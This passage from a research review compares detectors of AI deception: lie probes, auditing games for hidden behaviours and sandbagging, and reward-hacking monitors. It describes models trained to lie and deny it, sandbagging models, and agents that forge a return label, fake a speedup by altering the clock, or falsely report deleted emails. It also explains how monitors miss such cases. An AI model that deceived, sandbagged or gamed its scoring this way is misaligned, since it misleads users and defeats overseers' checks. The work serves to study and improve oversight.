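The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy on trained lying is almost at chance, but its AUROC is still 0.75. If the suspicion scores of lies and honest answers follow normal distributions with equal spread, the best balanced accuracy that any threshold can give is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(AUROC) / √2 ).

If the scores for lies and honest answers are normally distributed with equal variance, a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 can reach a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at best. The Apollo probe has this AUROC, and moving its threshold could recover about 16 of the 33 points of balanced accuracy it lost on trained lying. The Did-You-Lie probe has the same AUROC, but its balanced accuracy of 0.65 is already close to the best possible, so its lead over the Apollo probe on trained lying seems to come almost entirely from a better threshold. Unrelated Questions, with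 an AUROC of 0.62, could reach only about 0.59, so it mostly lost its ability to separate lies from honest answers. These estimates are rough because real scores may not be normally distributed, and the median AUROC and median balanced accuracy may come from different model organisms.

A strict threshold alone can produce such a low score. If the threshold flags exactly 1% of honest answers, a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 catches about 9% of lies under the same assumptions, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.54. Thresholds set the same way happened to work well on instructed lying.

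An auditor could instead set the threshold using control questions about the same subject, which requires honest answers but no known lies. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, tried thresholds of this kind on other data, flagging 1% of each dataset's own honest answers. None of the six detectors they tested this way caught half of the lies on any model. A well-placed threshold can't make up for a detector's poor separation of lies from honest answers when false alarms have to be this rare.

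### The correction to the Apollo probe's first result

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues reported the Apollo probe's best-known result, that it caught at least 96% of lies at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this figure only by copying what seems to be a threshold error in the released code.

The published method scores each response by averaging the probe's scores over its tokens, and sets the threshold at the value that 1% of ordinary responses exceed. The code instead set the threshold at the value that 1% of all the individual token scores from those responses exceed. Setting the threshold by the published method lowered the true positive rate on a set of role-played lies from 96% to 73.2%.

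A threshold based on tokens can be too low if short responses score high. Suppose 95 ordinary responses have 200 tokens each and low scores, and 5 have 10 tokens each and high scores. The short responses contribute only 50 of 19,050 tokens, or 0.3%, so the top 1% of tokens also includes tokens from the long responses. The threshold is then below the scores of all five short responses, and the detector flags at least 5% of ordinary responses instead of 1%.

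The correction can reverse a comparison between detectors. A rival that caught 85% of the same lies at a correctly set threshold would have looked 11 points worse than the Apollo probe before the correction, despite being 12 points better. The mistake doesn't affect the probe's original AUROC, which Wang and colleagues cite as 0.964.

That value may still not carry over to other models. Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on Claude Haiku 3.5, using the original datasets and nearly the same settings, and got an AUROC of 0.696. Using only the last token raised this to 0.816 at best. Changing the model while keeping the same kind of lie therefore reduced performance more than the median drop for the Apollo probe between instructed and trained lying. Cooney and colleagues found that the probe works well on many models more capable than Llama 3.3 70B, the model in the original study,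 so greater capability alone is unlikely to explain the poor result on Haiku.

### Was it the behaviour or the training?

The trivia test and the organisms differ in two ways. The organisms learned to lie through training, and they lie about themselves and what they know instead of about trivia. To separate the effects of these differences, Cooney and colleagues gave the ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B the system prompts they had used to create the gender organisms. This model denies knowing the user's gender because the prompt tells it to.

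| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed gender denials | AUROC, instructed gender denials |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.86–0.90 | 0.96 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.85 | 0.90–0.93 |
| Unrelated Questions | 0.51 | 0.65–0.70 |
| Apollo probe | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The Apollo probe and Unrelated Questions failed before any training had taken place, so the change of behaviour alone is enough to make them fail. Training may have made them worse, but their performance had little room to fall further. The Did-You-Lie probe still worked well before training, and Cooney and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning caused its later drop.

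The Did-You-Lie probe was trained on models that were told to lie and then deny it, which closely resembles the instructed gender denials. Its success may depend on the instruction, which is gone once the researchers remove the system prompt. The organisms may also hold the belief less firmly than a model that has just read it in its prompt. In that case some of the denials would not be lies, and the probe would be right not to flag them. The check on the reasoning makes this less likely but can't rule it out. The experiment also covers only one behaviour and one base model, so the split between behaviour and training might differ for invented citations or deliberately bad maths.

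A different study, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), found a large drop in a probe's AUROC without any training to lie. On two Llama models, the AUROCs were between 0.90 and 1.00 for responses that followed an instruction to deceive, but between 0.53 and 0.72 for deceptive responses without such an instruction. The drop is not visible when the two kinds of response are pooled, which gives AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98.

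### Rankings in *Liars' Bench*

*Liars' Bench*, by Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025), also includes trained and untrained liars. As Al Zami and colleagues describe it, the benchmark has 72,863 lies and honest responses in seven datasets, all written by the four open models under test. Two datasets come from models trained to lie, one that denies knowing the user's gender and one that gives false answers when a trigger appears. The other five come from models without this training, which lie, for example, when instructed to, in an insider-trading scenario or when a question has a harmful purpose.

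Probes trained on instructed lies scored near chance on most of the seven datasets, at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary responses. Only two of the datasets involve trained lying, so the probes must also have scored near chance on some of the others.

In the hardest dataset, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions that they can answer. The judge was the strongest detector on the benchmark overall, but it couldn't detect these lies because nothing in the text shows what the model knows. On Llama 3.3 70B, the benchmark's probe had an AUROC of 0.12, meaning it usually gave honest answers higher suspicion scores than lies. Al Zami and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the model's middle layer. Their probe usually scored lies above honest answers, but it flagged none of the lies at the usual threshold.

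A detector can get a high AUROC on this dataset without detecting lying. Of the 139 lies by Llama, 125 are denials of knowledge, whereas many of the honest responses are not. A detector that only checks whether the response denies knowing the answer gets an AUROC of 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues therefore also compared 78 lies and 112 honest responses that all read "I do not know the answer." On these, detectors derived from models playing deceptive and honest characters did no better on Llama than random directions in its activations.

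A detector of hidden knowledge did better. It is the difference between the model's average activations on 60 questions it could answer and 60 that nobody could, with the same denial written into every reply. This difference separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the four models, and narrowly on a third. On the model organisms trained to conceal the user's gender, it beat random directions by only a few hundredths on Llama and failed on Mistral. So even a detector that doesn't rely on differences in wording lost most of its advantage on trained lying.

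### When asking the model still works

A simple lie detector can still work on a model that has been trained to lie. Wang and colleagues compared detectors in five settings. Two used the ordinary Claude Sonnet 3.7, and three used Claude models that they had trained to lie or conceal something. For the simplest detector, they quoted the conversation back to the model and asked whether the assistant had said anything false. This gave an average AUROC of 0.82. The best method, which first trained the model on unrelated examples of honesty, reached 0.88. More complicated techniques did worse, and steering the model's activations towards honesty gave only 0.54.

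This looks more encouraging than the results on the Qwen organisms, but the two sets of models were trained differently. The three Claude models were trained to lie in particular situations, but not to defend those lies when asked about them in another context. Wang and colleagues say they put little effort into building models that lie consistently, whereas Cooney and colleagues trained theirs to deny the behaviour whenever asked. Two trained-lying settings can therefore favour different detectors.

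The average over five settings also hides differences between them. Wang and colleagues included the lies from MASK, which they expected to be easy to detect, to check that no method failed on an easy case. Scores were much lower for the model with a concealed goal of exploiting its reward system. In a setting with multiple-choice questions, a detector based on a single Claude Haiku 3.5 feature that represents "correct multiple-choice answer" was right every time, but it would be no use on open-ended questions about a model's goals.

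Hopkins and colleagues' fine-tuned detectors barely beat prompted models on unfamiliar kinds of lie but did much better on familiar ones. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC of Gemma 3 models from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data, but on other types it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75. Detectors trained on other lies could hardly detect sandbagging, although training on false claims of inability about text drawings did help them detect deliberately poor chess. A fine-tuned detector can therefore beat a prompted one by a wide margin or only slightly, depending on whether the test resembles its training data.

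### Can better probes detect trained lying?

Cooney and colleagues tested probes that each use a single layer of the model, and suggested trying several layers and more varied training data. In October 2026, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues reported in *Telling FIBS* that this works. They assembled 163,016 transcripts in which an earlier part of the conversation, or common knowledge, shows whether a statement is false, and trained probes on about 153,000 of them. Their most powerful probe is a small transformer that combines activations from six layers and many tokens.

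Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested their probe on two model organisms that both deny having the same hidden goal, one falsely and the other truthfully. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure and wording, but the probe separated the two sets of activations with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set on its training data, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe their probes as highly effective in the setting where Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective.

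In a comparison between two organisms, a probe might score one higher regardless of its output. Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared transcripts about a model's real hidden goal with transcripts about other goals, and the AUROC reached 0.997 in the best case. This comparison rules out a general difference between models, but the wording now varies with the goal, which could also affect the scores. Each comparison addresses the other's main weakness, so together they are good evidence that a probe can detect some trained lies.

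These results don't establish how probes rank against a chain-of-thought judge, because the researchers removed the reasoning that the judge needs. Any judge that reads only the identical denials would score at chance.

It is also unclear how far the original ranking would hold on other models. Cooney and colleagues measured the effect of capability only for instructed lying, so we can't infer whether trained lies become easier or harder to detect as models improve. Their organisms learned from responses to a system prompt, so they may resemble instructed liars more than a model that learned to lie elsewhere in its training would. The researchers also didn't train any organism to evade the detectors.

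All thirteen organisms come from two closely related models of the same size, and which detector is better can differ even between these two. On instructed lying, more varied training data raised the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B but lowered it from 0.95 to 0.82 on Qwen 3.5 27B.

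## Which auditing tools help on easy models, and which on hard ones?

Lie detectors are of limited use to an auditor who doesn't know what a model might be hiding. Researchers use auditing games to test tools for finding out what a model is hiding. One team trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and another team tries to identify it.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues described an early game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their model had learned to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Sheshadri and colleagues recount that three of the four teams found the objective. The game showed that auditors can uncover a concealed objective, but its results were not enough to rank their tools. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%, and teams differ in skill as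 well as in the tools they use. A team also can't play again once it knows the answer.

Trenton Bricken and colleagues later had AI agents investigate the same model. Researchers can rerun agents from scratch as often as they like, but more runs on one model only measure more precisely how well each tool works on that model. If its training happened to leave a trace that one tool detects, that tool will do best in every run. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that the results of such games can depend significantly on how researchers trained the model.

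### Four versions of each behaviour

*AuditBench* was designed to avoid relying on a single model. Its 14 behaviours include some that appear in most conversations, such as flattery, and some that need a particular context, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues trained four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, two on example conversations and two on invented documents. One model in each pair was then trained mildly against confessing, and the other received stronger training that also penalised admissions. This gives four groups of 14 models, each covering all the behaviours.

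The investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, worked with 13 tool configurations: chat alone, and chat with each of twelve tools.

Three of the black-box tools change what the target has to write. Prefilling lets the agent write the opening words of the target's reply. User persona sampling makes the target write the user's next message, and text completion gives it raw text to continue, outside any conversation. Each of these tools also has a scaffolded version, in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them and returns the results. The last black-box tool supplies 50 conversations from Petri, an automated auditor that had already questioned the target about a standard list of scenarios.

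Three of the five white-box tools help an auditor interpret the target's activations. Sparse autoencoders split the activations into features that people can understand, the logit lens translates activations from the middle of the model into words, and an activation oracle is a language model that describes activations in plain English. The other two tools steer the target by adding a vector to its activations. One vector pushes the target towards honesty, and the other pushes it towards the replies it gives when an auditor has written the opening words of a confession for it.

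The benchmark has 16 runs for each model and configuration, for a total of 11,648 investigations. A run succeeds if any of the agent's ten guesses is right.

| Tool added to chat | Success over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user persona sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
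| Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

### What the average hides

Scaffolded text completion added about 22 points to the success rate in this table, but it worked much better on document-trained models than on conversation-trained ones. Its success rate was 86.6% on document-trained models with the milder training against confession and 82.6% on those with the stronger training. Since the four groups are equally large, the overall figure of 58.0% implies that it averaged only about 31% on the conversation-trained models. The tool asks the target to continue a text, which is also how the document-trained models learned their behaviours, so it suits them unusually well.

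In the easiest group, the document-trained models with the milder training, chat alone succeeded in 40.2% of runs, and scaffolded text completion added 46 percentage points. In the hardest group, the conversation-trained models with the stronger training, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. That is about five extra successes in 224 runs, which could easily be chance.

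The average is even less informative for the white-box tools. The table shows how much the success rate changed when the agent had one of these tools, averaged over all five.

| How the models learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Change from chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Milder | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
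| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

These four changes average less than half a point from zero. A researcher who saw only that average might conclude that white-box tools make no difference, although they helped in one group and hurt in two.

If *AuditBench* had contained only the easiest group of models, its results would have favoured white-box tools, which use a model's internals, over chat alone. These tools raised the average success rate there from 40.2% to 46.9%, and most of them did more than that average suggests. Steering towards honesty fell 11 points below chat alone, so the other four must have averaged about 11 points above it. Results from the hardest group alone would have favoured giving the agent only chat. The preference for scaffolded black-box tools over white-box ones is more robust, because it held even in the group where the white-box tools did best.

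Part of the difference between the groups may come from how the researchers tuned the tools. They used 12 models set aside for development, all with the milder training against confession, to choose settings such as steering strength. Six of the 14 models in the easiest group were therefore among those used for tuning. Tuning the same tools on harder models might lead to a smaller drop.

The test models' general ability may matter too. The logit lens gave little benefit in any group, but *How to train your model organism* (Wang et al.) found that it recovers more from model organisms that have kept more of their original ability, with a rank correlation of 0.76 across 19 models.

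Easy and hard models can also differ because of an unintended fault. Sheshadri and colleagues searched 11,060 transcripts from their first set of models and found 2,240 in which the target continued past the end of its reply and invented the user's next message. All but five came from models with the stronger training against confession. The cause was an error in the training data, which the researchers corrected before retraining the affected models and repeating the experiments. In the worst case, the fault fell from 66.3% of responses to 0.6%. Without this correction, the error might have accounted for some of the extra difficulty of auditing those models.

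### When one behaviour decides the result

Each group has only 14 models, so a tool that exposes a single extra behaviour can noticeably raise its average. One behaviour is scepticism about AI regulation, which appears only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. In the easiest group, the agent identified it in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. Sparse autoencoders raised this to 8, because they showed features related to AI governance and criticism of governments, and the agent then asked about those subjects. Activation oracles raised it to 14, and scaffolded prefilling and text completion to 15. The 13 extra successes with activation oracles add 5.8 points to that tool's average for the whole group. Activation oracles also beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 models, so their advantage isn't confined to this behaviour. But the model with the regulation behaviour was one of the 12 used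 to tune the tools, so it is weak evidence of how they would perform on an unfamiliar model.

Another model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally. The auditing agent rarely discovered this through chat alone, and none of the white-box tools helped. With scaffolded user persona sampling, the target generated messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this lead and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one, both with the milder training. So a tool can work very well on a particular conversation-trained model, even though the average gain on such models is small.

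Two tools can also have nearly the same average but find different things. Two of the behaviours are deferring to users who are wrong and withholding information that might help someone harm an animal. Four models have each behaviour, so each tool had 64 runs per behaviour.

| Behaviour | Chat alone | With Petri conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Defers to users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 |
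| Protects animals | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64 |
| Both together | 77 of 128 | 78 of 128 |

These results don't fit a single scale of difficulty, because the behaviour that is easy for one configuration is the harder one for the other. An auditor who can do several runs might do better to vary the tools between runs than to repeat the one with the best average.

### Why useful output may not help an agent

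Some tools produce good evidence about the hidden behaviour but don't make the agent more successful. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. They noticed it by also testing the tools without an agent, in two ways. In one test, a language model reads all of a tool's output at once and makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. In the other, a model that already knows the behaviour judges whether each piece of output is strong evidence for it. The researchers then count the targets for which at least 10% of the pieces are strong evidence. This second test is much easier than an audit, because recognising evidence for a known behaviour is easier than working out an unknown one.

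The agent never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. With this plain version, it succeeded only about 15% of the time on the document-trained behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably brought out. When the agent had prefilling, it often supplied opening words that the target would probably have written anyway.

Other tools distracted the agent. After reading the Petri summaries, it questioned the target only about a third as often as it did with chat alone. In half of these runs, it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which it almost never considered otherwise. Steering towards honesty often made targets claim faults they didn't have, and the agent then spent its time on false leads.

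Even when the agent read the right evidence, it could draw the wrong conclusion. When one model can't solve a programming problem, it writes the expected test results into its code and presents this as a solution. The sparse autoencoders found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong hint, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding. Another model becomes much peppier as a conversation goes on. The Petri summaries described its rising enthusiasm, but the agent took it for flattery.

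The ranking of tools in *AuditBench* might therefore change with another agent. An agent that could write 100 varied prompts by itself would need scaffolding less, which accounts for about 23 points of success for text completion. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow as agents become more capable. Until then, if a language model can guess the behaviour from a tool's output alone and the agent can't, the developer should first try to shorten the output or change how the agent receives it.

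### A sandbagging game with an easy round and a hard one

*AuditBench* doesn't measure false alarms, because all 56 of its models have a hidden behaviour and the agent isn't penalised for submitting nine wrong guesses along with a right one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models, and false alarms were a large part of the difficulty.

The UK AI Security Institute ran these games with colleagues from FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on certain capability tests. A hidden key restored their performance, so the red team could prove that these models had the ability. A blue team, which didn't know about the key, had to estimate the probability that each model was sandbagging. To win, it had to give at least 90% to every sandbagger and no more than 50% to any harmless model, with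 evidence that the referee could follow.

In the trial game, the red team made only a token effort to win. It left the three harmless models unaltered. It trained one sandbagger on deliberate mistakes and the other on real mistakes made by weaker models.

For the final game, the red team tried to defeat the methods it expected the blue team to use. Two new sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, closely imitated a weaker model. Cedar did so on many kinds of tests, and Oak only on computer security puzzles. Oak and two of the harmless models also had odd but innocent habits, such as using too many double negatives. The third harmless model, Yew, was a small model padded to look larger. The blue team first worked without being allowed to train the models, and was then allowed to train them.

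| Game | Probability given to the sandbaggers | Probability given to the harmless models | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 91%, 49% | 15%, 15%, 30% | 1.00 |
| Final, without training | 25%, 93% | 92%, 91%, 95% | 0.33 |
| Final, with training | 96%, 49% | 92%, 49%, 95% | 0.58 |

The AUROC calculated here depends only on the order of the team's estimates. This helps because the rules rewarded extreme estimates, and Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated. In the trial, the blue team ranked both sandbaggers above all the harmless models, although it missed the 90% mark for one sandbagger. In the final game, it was right about one of the five models without training and two with training. At first, it declared only Cedar safe to deploy. These samples are very small, and even a random ordering of five models would rank the two sandbaggers highest one time in ten.

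### Which of the ten methods held up?

Taylor and colleagues assess ten methods. The blue team used mainly black-box methods in the trial, so for most of the other methods, evidence on easy models is missing or comes from other sources.

| Method | Easier models | Models in the final game |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Exposed one sandbagger | Missed Cedar and raised false alarms |
| Prompting for better performance | Gains that didn't repeat reliably | No clear separation |
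| Making the model write as the user | No success reported | No help |
| Deception probes | Not used | Worked on Cedar, failed on Oak, false alarms |
| Sandbagging probes | Not used | About as useful as deception probes |
| Adding noise to the weights | Large gains on models told to sandbag | Small, inconsistent gains |
| Sparse autoencoders | Not used | Suggestive features, no clear verdict |
| Training on one solved example from the same test | Worked on the trial models | Restored both sandbaggers, but improved some harmless models |
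| Training on an example from another test | Not used | Worked on Cedar, failed on Oak |
| Training the model not to refuse | Worked in earlier studies | No gains |

The researchers tried sandbagging probes, noise injection and sparse autoencoders only after they knew the answers, so the results on the final models don't show that a blue team could have won with these tools.

Reading transcripts was the most successful method in the trial. Using a search tool called Docent, the blue team noticed that one sandbagger made errors that look deliberate: it rounded to one decimal place when the task asked for two, and returned a table without its last row. In the final game, Cedar made the sort of mistakes a weaker model makes, and the team found nothing suspicious in them.

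The same method also caused false alarms, and not only on models with odd habits. Yew behaved like the small model inside it, which the team had as a trusted reference. The team still found it suspicious when Yew repeated commands that had already failed, because they expected more from a model of its apparent size. Docent had also returned 73 hits on one of the harmless models in the trial, but the team read those transcripts and attributed the failures to ordinary quirks.

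The red team changed both the sandbaggers and the harmless models between the two games, so the results can't show exactly how much each change contributed. Finding out would require testing the new sandbaggers alongside the original harmless models, and the old sandbaggers alongside the altered harmless models.

The deception probes would have improved the blue team's predictions if the team had trusted them. Cedar's probe scores were raised on many tests, and later analysis showed that they were lower when the red team supplied the key. But the probes also responded to double negatives, which caused false alarms on a harmless model. On Oak, they gave no higher scores when the model was sandbagging than when it wasn't. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a short summary of the work, describes the probes as somewhat effective in a first stage and undermined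 by false alarms later. But according to the full paper, the team first used the probes in the final game, and both the success and the false alarms occurred there.

Cedar and Oak are hard in different ways. Probes worked on Cedar, while prompting and transcripts revealed nothing. On Oak, the probes failed, but the transcripts contained suspicious tool errors, and changing the prompt raised its score on the security puzzles by 8 points. The blue team gave a 75% probability that Oak was sandbagging on those puzzles. Comparing the methods on only one of these models would have favoured probes if the model was Cedar and black-box methods if it was Oak.

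Adding noise to a model's weights may disrupt whatever makes it underperform. In models that the researchers had simply told to sandbag, the noise could roughly double performance. On tests where Cedar and Oak sandbagged, the average improvement was only 9%, compared with 4% where they performed well. The difference is statistically significant, but the method's results were inconsistent across tests, so it would have been hard to use for judging a single model.

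Of the ten methods, only training on a solved example worked on the easier models and was still clearly useful on the harder ones. The blue team took one correct solution by a stronger model, trained the target on it repeatedly, and measured how much the target's score on that test improved. This exposed Cedar, but the team ran out of time to try it on Oak's security puzzles. Later analysis found that it would have raised Oak's score there by about 35 points.

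Still, the method is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. One harmless model also gained 10 points on a science test, and the blue team still suspected it afterwards. The size of the gain isn't a reliable measure of sandbagging, since the key raised Oak's score by only 13 points. The source of these gains doesn't matter to a developer who only wants to know what a model can do, but an auditor who has to decide whether the model was hiding something needs to know how much a harmless model would have gained.

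### Why black-box tools won in one study and lost in the other

The best tools in *AuditBench* were black-box, but black-box methods did badly in the final sandbagging game. The models in *AuditBench* openly show their behaviour in some replies, so an agent with enough varied prompts has a good chance of seeing it. Cedar also showed its behaviour in its replies, but as wrong answers that looked like honest mistakes. More prompts would have produced more wrong answers without revealing whether Cedar could have answered correctly.

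Cedar may also be harder to catch by reading its output than a model that came to sandbag in some other way. The red team trained it directly to underperform, so it didn't have to reason about when to do badly. The AI Security Institute points out that a genuinely deceptive model would probably need to do this reasoning, which could make it easier to detect.

Some models on which prompting reveals nothing are easy to audit with another kind of tool. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train the target on examples of a behaviour that an auditor suspects, but update only a small random share of its parameters. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should learn it more readily than one that doesn't.

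They first tried this on five models with hidden behaviours, each matched with a control. Ten prompting attacks brought out the behaviour equally often in the models and their controls, so all ten failed and comparing them would not have shown which worked best. When they trained 5% of the parameters, all five models showed the behaviour more strongly than their controls. The share matters because neither model learns anything if too few parameters are trained, and both learn the behaviour fully if too many are.

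Kane and colleagues also distinguished seven *AuditBench* models from the ordinary Qwen3-14B they were built on, using examples related to the hidden behaviour only in topic. But they chose these models partly because the behaviour showed clearly before any further training, so the seven are probably among the easier ones. The method also tests a suspicion the auditor already has, whereas the agent in *AuditBench* has to come up with one. The researchers did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit, so how it ranks among auditing tools is still unknown.

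## Should methods be compared on misbehaviour that nobody planted?

In all these audits, researchers trained the models to misbehave, so a tool may have succeeded by picking up traces of that training. A model that misbehaves without anyone having trained or told it to has no such traces. These cases are also closer to what a deployed detector has to catch, such as a coding agent that rewrites the tests so its faulty program passes. This is reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by exploiting how its work is checked instead of doing the task.

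Smith and colleagues see some promise in test cases that nobody planted, because an agent's actions can show what it believes in a way that conversation can't. But they expect these cases to be at least as hard to label, since real situations allow more explanations of what the model did. Suppose an agent reports that its program works although the last test failed. It may be hiding the failure, it may have misread the output, or it may have learned in training that a language model grading its work gives more credit to convincing reports. Smith and colleagues think this last behaviour is probably reflexive, and that current models may not deceive strategically in natural settings at all. If so, natural transcripts would contain no strategic deception on which to test a detector.

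They still think the behaviour is worth detecting, because it does harm whatever its cause. Their objection matters little to someone choosing a monitor. A developer who wants to catch rewritten tests doesn't need to know why the agent rewrote them, and can label the behaviour from the altered file alone. The objection matters much more to a researcher who wants to use the result as evidence about models that deceive in pursuit of their own goals.

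### Ten cases in 10,000 transcripts

If one transcript in 1,000 contains the misbehaviour, a researcher who collects 10,000 transcripts can expect about ten cases, but would have to read every transcript to find them all. At ten minutes each, that would take about 1,700 hours.

If a detector catches eight of the ten, the 95% interval for its true positive rate runs from about 49% to 94%. Running two detectors on the same ten cases doesn't help much because, as explained earlier, an exact test needs at least six disagreements, all in the same direction. A detector that catches eight cases could be shown to beat one that catches two of the same eight, but not one that catches three. To narrow the interval to about ten points either side of 80%, the researcher would need around 60 cases, and so around 60,000 transcripts.

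Natural transcripts are much better for measuring false alarms. If a detector flags 1% of the 9,990 harmless transcripts, the 95% interval is only about 0.8% to 1.2%. The researcher hardly needs labels for this, because the ten real cases can change the overall share of flagged transcripts by at most 0.1 percentage points.

### When people review only what one monitor flagged

To save time, reviewers may read only the transcripts that a monitor flags. Suppose ten of 10,000 transcripts contain misbehaviour. The monitor flags 200, and the reviewers confirm misbehaviour in eight of them. Nobody reads the other 9,800 transcripts, which contain the remaining two cases, so the monitor appears to have caught eight cases out of eight rather than eight out of ten.

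Keeping only the cases that one method caught favours that method, as shown earlier. If a second monitor also catches eight of the original ten cases, but only six of the eight that were kept, its catch rate will seem to be 75% rather than 80%.

Reviewers can correct for this by also reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts and scaling up what they find. If they read 500 of the 9,800, each missed case in the sample stands for 19.6 missed cases overall. But there is a 90% chance that the sample contains neither of the two misses, in which case the monitor still looks perfect. If it contains one, the estimated true positive rate drops to 8 / (8 + 19.6), or 29%. Finding no misses in the sample is also compatible with about 57 misses overall, which would mean a true positive rate of 12%. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of the two misses, reviewers would have to read about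 7,600 of the unflagged transcripts. A small sample can therefore show that a monitor misses many cases, but it can't measure a good monitor's true positive rate when the behaviour is this rare.

Reviewers can read less if the researcher only wants to know which of two monitors catches more cases. They need to read only the transcripts that at least one monitor flagged, because a case that both missed doesn't change which caught more. In the example, they would read fewer than 400 transcripts if the second monitor also flagged 200, and would find that each monitor caught eight cases. They still wouldn't know how many cases both monitors missed. If the researcher later adds a third monitor, reviewers also have to read the transcripts that only this one flags.

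METR (2025), an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, reported a real case of this kind. An agent asked to make a piece of code run faster altered the clock so that the scoring program would measure a thousandth of the real time. A monitor based on OpenAI's o4-mini gave the run a suspicion score of 0 out of 10, with an explanation that the agent had not tampered with timers. People who read only the runs this monitor flagged would not have counted this one as a miss.

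### Pressure without an instruction to lie

Researchers can get more cases by putting agents in situations that tempt them to mislead. In *AgentDecept*, agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated applications such as email, shopping and payments. *AgentDecept* turns 257 tasks into 477 versions with added pressure, each paired with a version without it. A message may order the agent to leave part of the task undone, or threaten the agent's future use. A file may be corrupted, or a service may stop answering after a set number of queries. The agent can always respond honestly by telling the user what went wrong.

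One task was to return a cabinet and forward the return label to a friend, but the label file was unreadable. One agent told the user this. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the original file name, emailed it to the friend and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent got the higher score for completing the task.

Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, assigns the labels in two steps. It first extracts quotations that show what the agent claimed and disclosed, and what its tools returned. In a separate call, it decides from these quotations whether the agent materially misled the user and left the error uncorrected. The agent counts as knowing a tool's result only from the turn after the tool ran. The researchers repeat the procedure three times, and at least two verdicts must agree.

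These labels don't depend on the agent's motive, which avoids one of the difficulties that Smith and colleagues raise. But it also means that the labels can't be used to distinguish strategic misbehaviour from reflex. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota, deleted no emails and reported that it had deleted them all. It may have meant to deceive the user, or it may just tend to end tasks by announcing success.

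The researchers also trained and tested probes by replaying the agents' transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and using that model's activations instead of the agents' own. The result therefore shows how well a probe can detect deception from another model's processing of the text. The probe for falsification (explicit false claims) is the one mentioned earlier for its high AUROC (0.979) and poor detection at a strict threshold. The researchers tested it on 37 deceptive and 295 other runs by Gemini. The table adds two looser thresholds, with intervals calculated from the counts.

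| Neutral turns flagged | Deceptive runs caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (18.9%) | 9–34% |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (56.8%) | 41–71% |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) | 91–100% |

The false positive rates are for single turns, but the detection rates are for whole runs, which average 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, flagging 2% of turns would mean flagging about 28% of honest runs. But if the AUROC compares whole runs, it is so high that at most about 5% of honest runs can score above the 2% threshold. If more did, too many honest runs would outscore the 16 deceptive runs below the threshold.

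*AgentDecept* has no results for a rival method on these runs, so it doesn't yet rank methods. If someone adds a judge based on Gemini 3.8 Flash, its score will probably be inflated because the same model produced the labels.

This setting lies between planted and spontaneous misbehaviour. Nobody trained or told the agents to mislead users, but the researchers designed the temptation, and an agent might recognise it as a test. The researchers also reran 24 tasks in which Gemini 3.8 Flash had misled the user after an early notice, this time scheduling the notice for turn 15. The model misled the user in six of these runs, and in four of the six there was no sign that the notice had arrived. These four are close to spontaneous, although the researchers had chosen the tasks because the model had already been deceptive in them.

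The number of deceptive runs also depends on the model. Among the runs with a clear verdict, Gemini 3.1 Pro was deceptive in 114 of 459 and Claude Opus 5 in none of 472. A researcher who needs a detector for Claude Opus 5 would therefore have to test the detector on another model's deception or put Claude Opus 5 under stronger pressure to deceive.

### Natural and prompted cases in one dataset

METR's dataset MALT contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks, and includes both natural and prompted misbehaviour. It has 103 natural examples of reward hacking. METR found the natural cases through unusual scores, keyword searches and some automated classification, and people reviewed every one. The dataset also has 1,505 runs in which a system prompt told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag or sabotage the task.

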